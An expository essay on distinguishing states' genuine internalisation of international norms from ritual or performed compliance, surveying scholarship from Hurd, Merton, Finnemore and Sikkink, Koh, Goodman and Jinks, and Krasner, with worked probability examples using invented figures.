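# Telling internalised international norms from ritual compliance in state foreign policy

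## What internalisation and ritual compliance mean, and why they look alike

An international norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for states, such as the rule that police must not torture suspects. Scholars of international relations speak of internalisation when a government's decision-makers think a norm is right, or have followed it for so long that they no longer consider anything else. Ritual compliance is when a government goes through the forms a norm prescribes, such as signing agreements, submitting reports and hosting visiting experts, while the norm's purpose has little effect on what it does. The two are hard to tell apart because they often produce the same acts, but the difference matters for predicting what a state will do once attention moves elsewhere.

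The Convention against Torture requires its parties to report every few years to a United Nations committee of experts. A government might file on time, with forty pages on a new criminal statute and on training for prison staff. A justice minister who abhors torture would want that report filed, but so would a foreign minister who is thinking only of aid donors, in a country where the interrogators have never read the statute. Filing is therefore equally consistent with internalisation and ritual compliance, and the report's contents help tell them apart only if somebody can check them against how detainees are treated.

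In everyday talk, saying that a state "accepts" a norm can refer to commitment, implementation, compliance or internalisation. Commitment is a formal promise, made by signature, ratification or public declaration. Implementation means turning that promise into domestic law, budgets and procedures. Compliance is conduct that matches what the norm requires, whatever the reason for it. Internalisation means that decision-makers follow the norm because they believe it is right or take it for granted, rather than to gain rewards, avoid penalties or satisfy an audience. A state can commit to a norm and never implement it. It can also pass the statute and print the training manual but fail to comply because nobody pays the prison inspectors. A state whose police have never tortured anyone can comply with a ban on torture without having promised anything.

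### Three reasons to obey

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Ian Hurd (1999) sorts the reasons for obeying a rule into coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. A coerced state obeys because it fears punishment, and it cares about the rule's content mainly as a guide to what will be punished. A self-interested state obeys because it benefits from obeying. The two can look alike because a threatened state also calculates what is best for it. Hurd distinguishes them by the result. Coercion leaves a state worse off than before, while a self-interested state ends up better off than it would have under any available alternative. Legitimacy is the state's own belief that it ought to obey, whether because of the rule's content or because of the body or procedure that made it. Hurd does not claim that the rules states consider legitimate are good.

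Internalisation is the process behind legitimacy. On Hurd's account, an outside standard becomes part of how the actor understands its own interests, so that obeying the rule becomes a habit and breaking it takes thought. A state that has internalised a norm therefore no longer sees a conflict between the norm and its interests. For this reason, Hurd thinks it inconsistent to say, as people often do, that a norm is shown to be strong when a state obeys it against its own interests. An observer can still count the money, territory or votes that a government gave up, but the government may not have felt this as a loss.

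The three motives should leave different traces over time. When states comply because they are coerced, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and little compliance when the enforcer is not looking. Self-interested states keep recalculating and leave as soon as a better option appears. At any single moment, though, all three motives produce the same observable behaviour, compliance. Hurd argues that if we found that states follow a rule 20, 70 or 98 percent of the time, we could not say what that meant without knowing their motives.

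He considers five ways to identify those motives: compliance rates, the reasons leaders give for complying, the excuses they offer when they break a rule, the readiness of other powerful actors to defend an institution under threat, and an argument by elimination that fear and interest cannot explain the order we observe. He finds none of them conclusive. Leaders describing their own motives, for instance, have reason to pose as good international citizens or as hard-headed operators. But he also rejects the usual practice of assuming coercion or self-interest until somebody proves otherwise. That seems right, since a cynical reading of the torture report needs evidence just as much as a charitable one does.

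### Whose belief counts

Hurd treats each state as a single actor that can feel obliged to follow a legitimate rule, and he concedes that this assumption is contentious. It hides too much to help distinguish belief from performance. If only the leaders hold a norm, the state may abandon it when they leave office. If career officials hold it but their leader does not, its effect depends on how much they control. An agency can build a norm into its training and promotions until recruits pick it up without debate. A norm can also be part of the legal order, where judges apply it routinely and so bind politicians who think it nonsense. A statute that no judge or official applies implements the norm only on paper. A careful claim that a state has internalised a norm therefore specifies which people hold it and whether they decide the conduct in question.

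The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel (2001) notes in *Why Comply?* that when campaigners press a government to follow a norm, the activists may hold it sincerely while the ruling elite treats it merely as a constraint on behaviour. The elite still complies. Checkel therefore set out to explain compliance rather than socialisation, the process by which newcomers or holdouts are brought to follow a group's norms. He argued that scholars of socialisation focus on its end point, internalisation, and so neglect the threats, calculations and arguments that lead to it. In the working-paper version, he adds that research on socialisation often spans years or decades, while research on compliance usually covers a shorter period.

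This choice stops a researcher from inferring internalisation directly from conduct, but the question of motive remains. Checkel examines motives and attitudes alongside conduct because a correlation between a norm and what states do could have other causes.

### Ritualism, from Merton to human rights treaties

The idea of ritual compliance has a separate origin in sociology. In *Social Structure and Anomie*, Robert Merton (1938) asked how people adapt when a society gives them both goals to pursue and approved means of pursuing them. Conformists accept the goals and the means. Innovators keep the goal but drop the approved means, like a fraudster who wants wealth. Retreatists give up both, and rebels try to replace both. Ritualists drop the goal as out of reach but keep following the rules. Merton briefly mentions the bureaucrat for whom procedure has become an end in itself.

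Merton traces ritualism to an "extreme assimilation of institutional demands", so his ritualist is not a hypocrite and, if anything, has absorbed the rules too well. He also warns that his categories describe how people play a role in a given situation, and that the same person may shift between them from one activity to the next. Applied to states, this means a government may be ritualist about torture and sincere about civil aviation.

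In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) applied Merton's scheme to nursing homes in the United States, England and Australia. They define ritualism as accepting the institutionalised means to a regulatory goal while losing all focus on the goal. At one American home, inspectors had required goals in residents' care plans, so staff wrote easy ones, such as having a resident refrain from putting food in a purse on three days out of seven. Nobody had filled in a medication sheet for a month, and a doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank ones in advance. The inspectors believed the home should probably close, but they let it off lightly because a nursing home's lawyer had recently given them a punishing time over another enforcement action and they did not want to repeat the experience. Braithwaite and colleagues call the inspection ritualistic too, so an inspection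 record used as evidence may reflect ritualism by the inspectors as well as by the home.

The Australian international lawyer Hilary Charlesworth heard about this work in a seminar. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Law as a site of politics (Part II)* (2016), she recalls hearing that nursing home operators rarely fought a new rule, such as one on bath water temperature. They accepted it and then acted so as to appear to comply, which she calls "a performance of compliance". She thought countries often treated human rights treaties the same way, and held a research fellowship on rights and ritualism from 2010 to 2015. *Empty Rituals or Workable Models?* uses the concept to test the design of a proposed treaty on business and human rights, on the principle that a new instrument should not encourage formalistic and superficial compliance.

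The meaning of "ritualism" has changed somewhat since Merton, whose bureaucrat believes in the procedure. Writers on human rights also use the word for governments that, more cynically, adopt the language of rights to keep scrutiny away. Ritual compliance as defined here covers both, since the test is whether the norm's purpose affects conduct. Sincerity alone is therefore weak evidence of internalisation, because a diplomat may care deeply about filing the torture report on time without ever having thought about how prisoners are treated.

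Ritual also differs from ritualism. Charlesworth, in *Introduction to Dossier on Human Rights Rituals*, treats collective rituals as events that give structure to social life, and in the Völkerrechtsblog interview she says they can sometimes work against ritualism. Her example is the Universal Periodic Review, a UN procedure that Charlesworth and Larking (2015), in *Introduction*, describe as designed to examine the human rights practices of all countries equally. She says some states take part in a ritualistic spirit, but the ceremony can still put pressure on them to change their practices. Ritualistic participation today is therefore weak evidence about what the same officials will believe in ten years.

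### Belief against conduct

Crossing belief with conduct gives four cells. The examples are invented and all concern the norm against torture.

| | Conduct appears to match the norm | Conduct plainly departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-makers hold the norm** | Sincere compliers: the government opens police stations to unannounced visits and acts on what the visitors find | Believers who lack the capacity: ministers want torture to stop but cannot pay or supervise the rural police, and their report is six years late |
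| **Decision-makers do not hold it** | Performers: the foreign ministry files a punctual report and the interrogators carry on as before | Open rejecters: the government stays out of the treaty and defends harsh interrogation in public |

Despite its label, the performers' cell includes not only governments that just file reports but also governments that really have ended torture, solely because a lender demanded it. The second group complies in full without having internalised the norm. The difference between the two groups matters enormously to a prisoner, but it may matter little to someone forecasting what happens when the loan is repaid.

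Observers probably misjudge states that believe in a norm but lack capacity more often than any others, because their late and patchy reports look like indifference. Whether a report is punctual and well drafted depends partly on how many lawyers the foreign ministry employs, so a rich state that complies only ritually can easily outscore a poor state that believes in the norm. Hurd points out that an actor can even break a rule out of conviction, when it thinks the law conflicts with a norm it considers legitimate.

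The table also leaves out compliance by coincidence. A landlocked country without a whaling fleet complies with a ban on whaling, but it does not need to believe in the ban or have an audience to do so, and it would behave the same way if the ban did not exist. Such cases raise the compliance rate of almost any treaty. They are one reason to be unimpressed by the legal scholar Louis Henkin's remark, which Hurd quotes, that nearly all nations observe nearly all of international law nearly all of the time.

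### How much a sign is worth

No single act shows whether a state has internalised a norm or only performs compliance, so an observer has to judge how much evidence each act provides. That depends on how much more likely the act is if the state has internalised the norm than if it hasn't. An act that nearly every state performs provides almost no evidence, even when it is done with great ceremony.

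In a simplified example with invented numbers, every state is either an internaliser or a performer, and 300 out of 1,000 states are internalisers, so the chance that any given state has internalised the norm is 30%. If 95% of internalisers and 80% of performers ratify the treaty, 285 internalisers and 560 performers ratify. Internalisers then make up 285/845, or about 34%, of the ratifiers, so learning that a state has ratified raises the estimated chance that it has internalised the norm by about four percentage points.

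A different sign is that the state makes a real sacrifice to comply where it has no audience. If 60% of internalisers and 10% of performers do this, the sign picks out 180 internalisers and 70 performers, so 72% (180/250) of those showing it are internalisers.

| Sign (invented figures) | Internalisers who show it | Performers who show it | Ratio | Chance of internalisation if present | If absent |
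|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 34% | 10% |
| Costly compliance without an audience | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% | 16% |

Multiplying odds of 3 to 7 by the ratio of 6 gives 18 to 7, which is again 72%. Hurd's traces explain why complying unobserved and at a disadvantage is good evidence of internalisation. A coerced state tends to lapse when the enforcer isn't watching, and a self-interested one when obeying no longer benefits it. The 10% of performers who still comply might do so by coincidence, or because they wrongly think that someone is watching.

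Ratification is poor evidence of belief, but a failure to ratify would cut the estimate from 30% to about 10% (last column), because on these figures almost every believer ratifies. That inference would fail in a country whose legislature blocks treaties of all kinds.

Five signs as weak as ratification would together bring the estimate to only about 50%, even if they were independent of one another. Signing, reporting and sending a delegation to the review meeting are far from independent, since the same few people in a foreign ministry may arrange all three for the same reason.

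The harder problem is that the observer doesn't know these percentages. Estimating them requires states whose real motives have been revealed in some other way, such as by opened archives. Performers may also change their behaviour. If governments come to expect that journalists or defectors will expose what they do unobserved, more performers will behave well even then. If the share who do so rises from 10% to 40%, the same costly act raises the estimate from 30% to only 39%. Outsiders also seldom have a record of conduct that really has no audience, more or less by definition.

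## How state elites come to accept a norm

An observer could make a better guess at those percentages by knowing how officials came to accept the norm. Officials who were convinced by an argument should keep to the norm after the donors leave, while those who only wanted to keep their standing among their peers might not. Since the late 1980s, political scientists and lawyers have proposed at least half a dozen accounts of how officials come to accept norms. These accounts overlap, often using different names for much the same thing, but they lead to different expectations about what remains once the pressure stops.

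### The life cycle of a norm

In the best-known account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) divide a norm's development into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. They argue that different people and motives drive each stage.

During emergence, campaigners whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Such campaigners need an organisation to work from, and they have to persuade people that a practice that seems normal is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain these campaigners' motives without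 mentioning empathy, altruism or belief in the idea.

Once enough states have adopted the norm, it cascades. Governments that have adopted it press the others with praise and censure, sometimes backed by sanctions or aid, and international organisations and activist networks join in. Holdouts now give way even without domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest they do so for legitimation, conformity and esteem. Foreign approval helps a government at home, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it. Governments also want to show that they belong, and leaders want to think well of themselves.

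At the internalisation stage, people stop discussing the norm, just as hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote. Professional training can help internalise a norm because it teaches people what to value as well as what to do. Ministries full of lawyers or ecologists tend to make policy that reflects what those professions take for granted. Training can also make people resist a norm, as when economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Habit can also lead to internalisation. Officials who work together for years on technical tasks may come to trust and identify with one another, although nobody set out to change their minds.

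Women's suffrage is the main case. Finnemore and Sikkink date the campaign from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848. By 1930 twenty states had adopted women's suffrage, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. They rely on a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, which found that before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, whereas afterwards countries did so without any. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted the norm ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain, so the great powers did not impose it.

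Twenty states were about a third of the total in 1930, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them. They offer this tentatively and acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict it. A historian could also easily see a threshold at one third where none exists. Suppose each adopter simply makes a holdout slightly more likely to follow, so that the rate of new adoptions is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of states that have the norm. This is the ordinary curve for the spread of a rumour, and it has no tipping point. Adoption starts slowly and is fastest when p is one half, but at one third the rate is already 89% of its peak (2/9 against 1/4). The change in causes around 1930 is therefore better evidence of tipping than the change in pace.

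Which states adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and they also count states with unusual moral standing as critical. In the campaign to ban anti-personnel landmines, a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical. Britain and France, which both produced them, came to support the ban in mid-1997, and South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments. The norm cascaded even though the United States did not join.

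Finnemore and Sikkink count 60 states, about a third of the total, behind the landmine ban by May 1997, and then mistakenly write that 124 states ratified the treaty that December. The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa that month. The usual count is 122 signatures at the ceremony, and only a few of those governments ratified on the spot. The fortieth ratification, which the treaty needed to enter into force, came in September 1998. The error does little harm to the claim that support spread fast, but it matters for their suggestion that a treaty's entry into force can serve as a proxy for critical mass. By that measure, the landmine norm reached critical mass only after its cascade. The error also implies that over a hundred governments had made a binding promise, when most of them had not yet done so.

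Not every norm is equally likely to get this far. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several hypotheses about which ones do:

- Governments that feel insecure about their standing should be keener to adopt. One study they cite explains Japan's greater openness than Germany's to refugee norms in this way.
- Clear and specific norms should do better than vague ones.
- Norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people should travel well, especially where the chain from cause to harm is short, and so should norms of legal equality.
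- A new norm gains from resembling an old one, as the ban on chemical weapons gained from the older ban on poison.

The evidence for the claim about bodily harm is mixed. The claim would explain why the temperance campaign failed when many of the same people succeeded with suffrage. But Richard Price, who studied the chemical weapons taboo, objects that other weapons are just as terrible and nobody has prohibited them in the same way.

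On this account, the date a state adopted a norm is evidence about its motives. An early adopter had little foreign approval to gain, while a state that joined during the cascade may have wanted only to belong. Early adopters also had audiences to please, such as suffragists outside parliament, so the difference is one of degree. A state that joined during the cascade should keep complying for as long as it cares what other states think, and a state that has internalised the norm should comply regardless. But Finnemore and Sikkink note that internalisation is hard to see. Officials who take a norm for granted don't mention it, so their silence looks the same as that of officials who have forgotten it.

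### One government under pressure

The life cycle describes a whole population of states. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), followed individual governments instead, using pairs of countries from several regions. Their "spiral model" has five phases.

The process begins with repression, in which a government silences its opponents so thoroughly that little news gets out. If activists abroad obtain information and publicise it, the government moves to denial, rejecting the criticism and usually the right of foreigners to make it. Under continued pressure it makes tactical concessions, such as releasing some prisoners or signing a treaty, to win back aid or quieten its critics. Leaders tend to misjudge the effects of these concessions, which give the opposition at home room to organise. Officials who have claimed to respect rights can no longer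 dispute that they should, and end up arguing about whether they do. In the next phase, prescriptive status, the government ratifies treaties, writes the norm into law, sets up complaints procedures and speaks of the norm in the same way to every audience. In the last phase, rule-consistent behaviour, it also acts in line with the norm.

Governments' motives change as they come to accept a norm. They bargain at first, are then drawn into real argument, and finally follow the rule out of institutional routine. For this to happen, the activist network must keep up pressure from outside, some opposition must survive inside the country, and the government must be vulnerable, either because it needs foreign money or because it cares what foreigners think. If the pressure stops during the phase of tactical concessions, a relapse is likely. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink thought that even a government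 at prescriptive status needed continued pressure before its police and soldiers would change their behaviour.

The model makes belief and performance harder to separate, because tactical concessions are often ritual compliance but are also how internalisation starts. An observer who sees a government in that phase cannot tell from the concessions alone whether it will go further. The requirement of consistent speech is more useful. If a minister defends the norm to donors but mocks it before a home crowd, the norm has not reached prescriptive status, however many treaties the country has ratified.

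### In the committee room

Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, distinguishes three mechanisms by which an institution might socialise the officials who attend its meetings: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion, his term for persuasion.

With strategic calculation, officials adapt their behaviour to gain a benefit, such as membership of an organisation. This is not internalisation, although it may start the process. Role playing is less deliberate. People cannot weigh every choice afresh, so they take cues from the group they work in and learn what it expects of someone in their position. An official from an interior ministry who joins a committee on prison standards soon learns which objections sound reasonable there and which sound crude. She may follow these expectations for years without asking whether she agrees with them.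 Checkel calls role playing Type I socialisation. In Type II, officials come to believe the norm is right, and they adopt the group's interests or even its identity.

Checkel expects role playing where contact is long and intense, and among officials who already have experience of international work. He expects persuasion only under narrower conditions. In *Persuasion in International Institutions*, Checkel (2002) looks at the size of the group, how political the setting is, whether there is an audience and whether the participants are novices. An official should be easier to persuade if she is new to the subject and has few settled beliefs about it, if the persuader belongs to a group she respects and argues without lecturing, and if they talk in private.

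Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied Chinese diplomats in arms control bodies, uses three similar mechanisms: mimicking, social influence and persuasion. In mimicking, newcomers copy what others do because they don't yet know how to behave and copying is safe. Social influence works through praise and shame, which Johnston calls backpatting and opprobrium, and it produces public conformity without private agreement. Persuasion produces both public conformity and private agreement. Mimicking differs from role playing because it occurs in the first months in an unfamiliar body, while role playing takes long exposure.

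Johnston also points out that social influence and persuasion work best in different kinds of institution. Social influence relies on praise and shame, which are most effective when membership is large and votes are recorded, because more people can give praise and everyone can see who deserves it. Persuasion works best in a small group whose members have some freedom from instructions. The design of a body therefore gives some indication of which process could have occurred there, and a government that changed its vote in a public roll call probably did so with the audience in mind. Persuasion is harder to document because it is most likely in the settings that leave the least public record.

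The two types of socialisation should also differ in their effects when officials change posts. An official who has only learned the role expected in one setting may drop it when she returns to her ministry. If she has changed her mind, she should keep her new view and argue for it there. But even a state whose delegates are sincere may later abandon the norm, because it can recall them and their successors may never have heard the arguments.

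### Fitting in

Two American law professors, Goodman and Jinks, have done most to develop the idea that states conform because of their surroundings. *How to Influence States* (2004) describes acculturation as a social process, distinct from both coercion and persuasion, in which officials adopt the beliefs and practices of the culture around them. Some of the pressure is internal, because people find it uncomfortable to differ from a group they identify with, and some comes from others' approval or contempt.

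Goodman and Jinks distinguish persuasion, in which an official considers the content of a norm and finds it good, from acculturation, in which she responds to her relationship with a group. An acculturated official would probably have adopted a different norm if the group had held one, so they describe acculturation as incomplete internalisation. It differs from material inducement because the rewards and penalties are social. The effect should be stronger when the group matters to the official, is close at hand and has many members who conform.

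Some of the evidence comes from similarities between states that have little else in common. One study that Finnemore and Sikkink cite suggests that developing countries may buy high-technology weapons more for status than for their usefulness in war. If governments buy expensive aircraft for this reason, they plausibly set up human rights commissions for it too.

Acculturation and persuasion lead to the same conduct when a donor withdraws its money, because neither depended on the money. A better test is how officials respond when neighbouring states start to abandon a norm. Acculturated officials should gradually abandon it too, while persuaded ones should object. Such moments are rare, but they are far better evidence than another decade of compliance while the neighbours also comply.

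Goodman and Jinks have also argued that human rights treaties should aim for universal ratification first and leave enforcement until later, so that more states come under the group's influence. This may be good policy, but if it succeeds, almost every state will ratify, and ratification will be even weaker evidence of what any of them believes.

### Courts and experts

The accounts so far depend on what officials think. The international lawyer Harold Koh puts more weight on legal institutions. His *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999) describes a process of interaction, interpretation and internalisation. Someone brings a dispute, for example by suing the government. A court or another body then decides what the international norm requires in that case, and its interpretation enters domestic law, where officials apply it in later cases.

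Koh places the relations between rules and conduct on a scale from coincidence through conformity and compliance to obedience. He uses "compliance" more narrowly than this report does, to mean following a rule only for outside reasons, such as avoiding a fine. He calls internalised compliance "obedience". A driver doing 100 miles an hour who brakes to 60 on seeing a police car complies with the speed limit, in Koh's sense, without obeying it. People who routinely keep to the limit when nobody is watching have internalised it. Koh thinks most law works this way, both at home and abroad, since no police force could watch every driver.

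Harold Koh distinguishes social internalisation, in which a norm has wide public support, from political internalisation, in which political leaders back it, and legal internalisation, in which it becomes part of the legal system. One can happen without the others. Legal internalisation should survive a change of government better than a minister's private conviction, because removing the norm takes a new statute or an open fight with the courts. But it requires courts that can bind the executive, and where judges answer to the president, they may endorse the norm in a ruling without changing what the government does.

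Geisinger and Stein (2007), in *A Theory of Expressive International Law*, complain that Koh describes internalisation without really explaining how it happens. That seems fair of the general theory, since repeated lawsuits might make officials believe in a norm or might make them better at drafting defences. Even so, Koh's account gives outsiders a way to check for internalisation, by seeing whether judges and officials apply the norm in ordinary cases that no foreign government is following.

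Norms can also enter government through experts. Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Governments turn to them when a problem is technical and ministers are unsure what their own interests are. The experts define the problem, propose a response and sometimes take jobs in the agencies that carry it out.

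Haas's best-known case is the clean-up of the Mediterranean. As Finnemore and Sikkink summarise it, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Haas found the strongest support for the programme in countries where these ecologists had gained a firm position in the administration. Emanuel Adler described a related process in nuclear arms control. American strategists and scientists developed the idea that both superpowers would be safer if neither could hope to win by striking first, and carried it into the US government. Contacts with Soviet scientists helped to spread it to Moscow before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

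The conditions under which experts can persuade state elites are demanding. Experts have less influence when they disagree among themselves, as AI researchers do about catastrophic risk, because ministers can then choose which advice to follow. It is also hard to show that experts changed anyone's mind, because a government that had already decided to act on pollution would hire ecologists anyway. Support for the norm after the pressure ends should depend mostly on staffing. An agency staffed by people who believe in the norm will keep pressing for it, but the finance ministry can still cut the agency's budget.

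### Whether a state can change its mind

Most of these theories are about states, but persuasion, esteem and discomfort happen to people. Alvarez (2005), in *Do States Socialize?*, criticises Goodman and Jinks on this point, calling their account "oddly depopulated". He says that in ordinary speech the word "socialise" applies to people, not states.

He tests their theory on Britain and the Genocide Convention, using a history Brian Simpson wrote from government archives. Britain had just helped to defeat a genocidal regime and had no plans to commit genocide itself. Yet it nearly voted against the convention in 1948 and took more than twenty years to ratify it. Home Office lawyers worried about extradition requests from governments pursuing political vendettas, and the Foreign Office worried about Britain's standing abroad. Officials who disliked the treaty found that they could delay it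 for years with paperwork. A Jewish member of parliament kept raising the matter, and a new Labour government finally got the bureaucracy to act.

Much of this fits Goodman and Jinks's account. In 1948, British representatives held back from dissenting because they did not want to be the only ones. The officials who later won the argument for ratification cited international prestige, possible charges of anti-Semitism and the embarrassment of remaining among the last holdouts with apartheid South Africa. Alvarez accepts that this could plausibly be called socialisation, but he objects that nobody involved was imitating others unthinkingly. They weighed specific advantages and disadvantages at length, even for a largely symbolic act, and he suspects they would have said the outcome served Britain's interests.

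Goodman and Jinks (2005), in *International Law and State Socialization*, concede that states as such are not coerced, persuaded or acculturated, and that what a state does ultimately reflects the socialisation of the individuals who matter. They also agree that scholars need more detailed research on how this works. The concession keeps the theory viable, but it makes any claim about a particular state harder to prove, because a researcher has to trace the group's influence through particular officials.

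The archives seem to support both sides on the question of mimicry. British officials deliberated, so acculturation cannot mean only copying without thought. But much of their deliberation was about how Britain would look to other states, and hardly anybody seems to have changed their view of whether genocide was wrong. This is consistent with group pressure working through ordinary cost-benefit memoranda. Geisinger and Stein's model includes a similar idea: rational actors seek the regard of others and may change their beliefs as well as their conduct in the process. If they are right, the line between acculturation and calculation is less clear than Goodman and Jinks would like, and officials' own explanations will not always show which was at work.

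The objection does less damage to Koh, because a court does not need a mind of its own to follow precedent.

Alvarez has two other objections that I would expect a practitioner to press harder. The first is that a process that took two decades in a law-abiding democracy may be too slow to be much use to policymakers. The second is that a theory of why states ratify does not explain when they go on to prevent abuses. Goodman and Jinks could answer that incomplete internalisation was never supposed to guarantee full compliance. They would be right, but that does not explain how internalisation becomes complete.

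### Norms that go backwards

The names of the models suggest movement in one direction, and none of their sequences includes a stage for decline. In one, norms emerge, cascade and become internalised. In another, governments move along a spiral from repression to good conduct. Geisinger and Stein quote a later article in which Koh describes a state moving "from coercion to persuasion to internal acceptance".

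Defenders of these models can point out that Finnemore and Sikkink explicitly say that completing the life cycle is not inevitable, that many norms never reach the tipping point, and that new norms must compete against the standard set by established ones. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink revisited their model in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013) and gave more attention to the gap between commitment and compliance. They asked, among other things, whether a government is democratic, whether it controls its own territory, and whether the people who made the commitment are the ones who must carry it out.

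These replies deal with norms that stall. They offer less on norms that weaken after states have accepted them, as when several European countries left the landmine treaty over fears of Russia. This is partly because the cases chosen (suffrage, the Red Cross and the landmine ban) were all successes in 1998, and it is hard to learn why norms fail by studying mostly successes.

Recent work suggests that the idea of a single path may be wrong altogether. In *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025) distinguish norms from practices, the patterned, meaningful things that groups do largely without reflection. They argue that Finnemore and Sikkink recognised both at the outset but then studied only norms. The two can change separately. International rules still suggest that states should declare war before waging it, but governments have largely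 stopped making declarations since the Second World War. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 outlawed war without any matching change in what states did, although it may have helped later norms against aggression to develop.

Bernstein and colleagues describe four ways norms and practices can interact. They may support each other, so that little changes. People may act differently by accident, through a kind of incompetence, and so start a new pattern. New skills or new rules may open a gap between what people do and what the norm prescribes. Finally, someone may deliberately contest the norm. The scheme does not predict which of these will happen, and Bernstein and colleagues say they are agnostic about ultimate causes. It is more useful for recording change without assuming that the change is an improvement.

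Habit is uncertain evidence of internalisation. Finnemore and Sikkink treat it as a route to accepting a norm, but people can become just as used to ignoring one. Bernstein and colleagues give another difficult example, United Nations peacekeeping. Outside observers see large changes in when peacekeepers use force and how far they help to extend a state's authority, yet the peacekeepers often say that they are as impartial as ever. They may be sincere, in which case they have internalised a norm of impartiality whose content has changed. An observer therefore has to find out what officials think a norm requires before asking whether they hold it.

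### The mechanisms compared

Geisinger and Stein object that Goodman and Jinks list several social processes but cannot say which will operate in a given case. This is largely true of the whole literature. The mechanisms can also follow one another in a single country. For example, a government may comply to get a loan, its officials may then learn the role expected of them, and their successors may grow up with the rule. The last column of the table lists what to expect from each mechanism, based on the theories rather than on research findings.

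| Mechanism | Why officials comply | Depth of acceptance | Expected persistence once pressure stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic calculation | Rewards or penalties | None needed | Ends with the reward or threat, unless law or habit has taken over |
| Mimicking | They are unsure what to do, and copying is safe | Very shallow | Inertia may preserve it until officials work out what they want |
| Social influence | Praise and shame | Public conformity without private agreement | Lasts while the audience is watching and its opinion matters |
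| Acculturation | They identify with a group and dislike being out of step | Partial | Lasts while the group matters to them and keeps the norm itself |
| Role playing | Their position calls for it | They know the part but need not agree with it (Type I) | Lasts in that setting, and may lapse when they leave it |
| Persuasion | They think the norm is right | Full, for those persuaded (Type II) | Survives the loss of rewards and audience, but not always a change of personnel |
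| Legal internalisation | Domestic law requires it | Varies, and ministers need not agree | Lasts until somebody repeals the law or stops applying it |
| Expert communities and professional training | It is part of doing the job properly | Deep among the professionals, uncertain among ministers | Lasts while the professionals keep their posts and influence |
| Habit | They do not consider an alternative | Taken for granted | Lasts until a shock or a high cost makes them think about it |

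## How states come to perform norms they do not hold

A government can also perform a norm without having started on any of these paths. It may be copying the outward form of a modern state, trying to satisfy audiences with opposing demands, sparing its own companies an expensive rule, or imitating governments that actually comply. The four explanations differ on whether anyone intends to deceive, and therefore on what would make governments do what they say.

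### Copying the form of a proper state

Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997), in *World Society and the Nation-State*, imagine the discovery of an unknown society on an island. It would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, a census, economic statistics and citizens with a standard list of rights. Anyone could predict this without knowing the island's history, because the model of what a state should be comes from outside, spread by economists, educators and international organisations. On this view, known as world society theory, officials follow that model more than they make their own choices.

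Very different countries change in the same ways at about the same time. Women's university enrolment, for example, rose quickly in rich and poor countries and in Western and Islamic ones. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, decided to report school enrolments as if every country had six years of primary school and two three-year stages of secondary school. Many countries later organised their schools that way, generally without asking whether it suited them.

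Copying leads to decoupling, a lasting gap between formal policy and practice, because the forms are easier to adopt than the substance. The island could set up an education ministry much sooner than it could build schools. Meyer and colleagues describe how a state that cannot run a programme writes a plan for it, and one that cannot manage the plan puts the principle in its constitution. The most sweeping promises therefore tend to come from the states least able to keep them. *The World Polity and Political Culture* (2012) also points out that a state can adopt these models without reorganising its society, and that conformity may bring aid, loans and credit.

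Poverty can cause decoupling even where ministers are sincere. A rise in revenue, such as from an oil boom, can partly test for this, because a gap caused by poverty should then shrink, whereas ministers who never cared about schools would leave them much as they were. Copied policies also sometimes change practice. Women did enrol and study, and the school stages that began as a reporting convention became the way children were taught.

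### Two audiences

The political scientist Stephen Krasner sees rulers as acting more deliberately. In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), he assumes that rulers want to stay in power. They depend on supporters at home and often on foreign governments or lenders, and these groups want different things. International norms do not settle the conflict, because they clash with one another (non-intervention with human rights, for instance) and no authority above states decides which should prevail. A ruler can therefore endorse a norm for one audience and break it for another. Krasner calls the hypocrisy organised because it is a lasting feature of international politics, in which everyone professes certain norms while knowing that states break them.

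A state may perform a norm it does not hold to gain recognition, as Romania did after the Congress of Berlin in 1878. The European powers made recognition of its independence conditional on equal rights regardless of religion, but most Romanian Jews were not citizens and many Romanian politicians wanted to keep it that way. Romania amended its constitution in 1879, but apart from a group of war veterans, it admitted Jews to citizenship only one at a time, by individual act of parliament, and very few got through. The powers recognised the country after the amendment, although its politicians had given up almost nothing.

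Lack of money does not explain this gap. On Krasner's account, rulers act to satisfy whichever audience matters more to their survival, and their conduct changes when the balance between audiences changes. They should therefore say different things to different audiences, whereas officials who are merely copying a model have no reason to say anything different at home.

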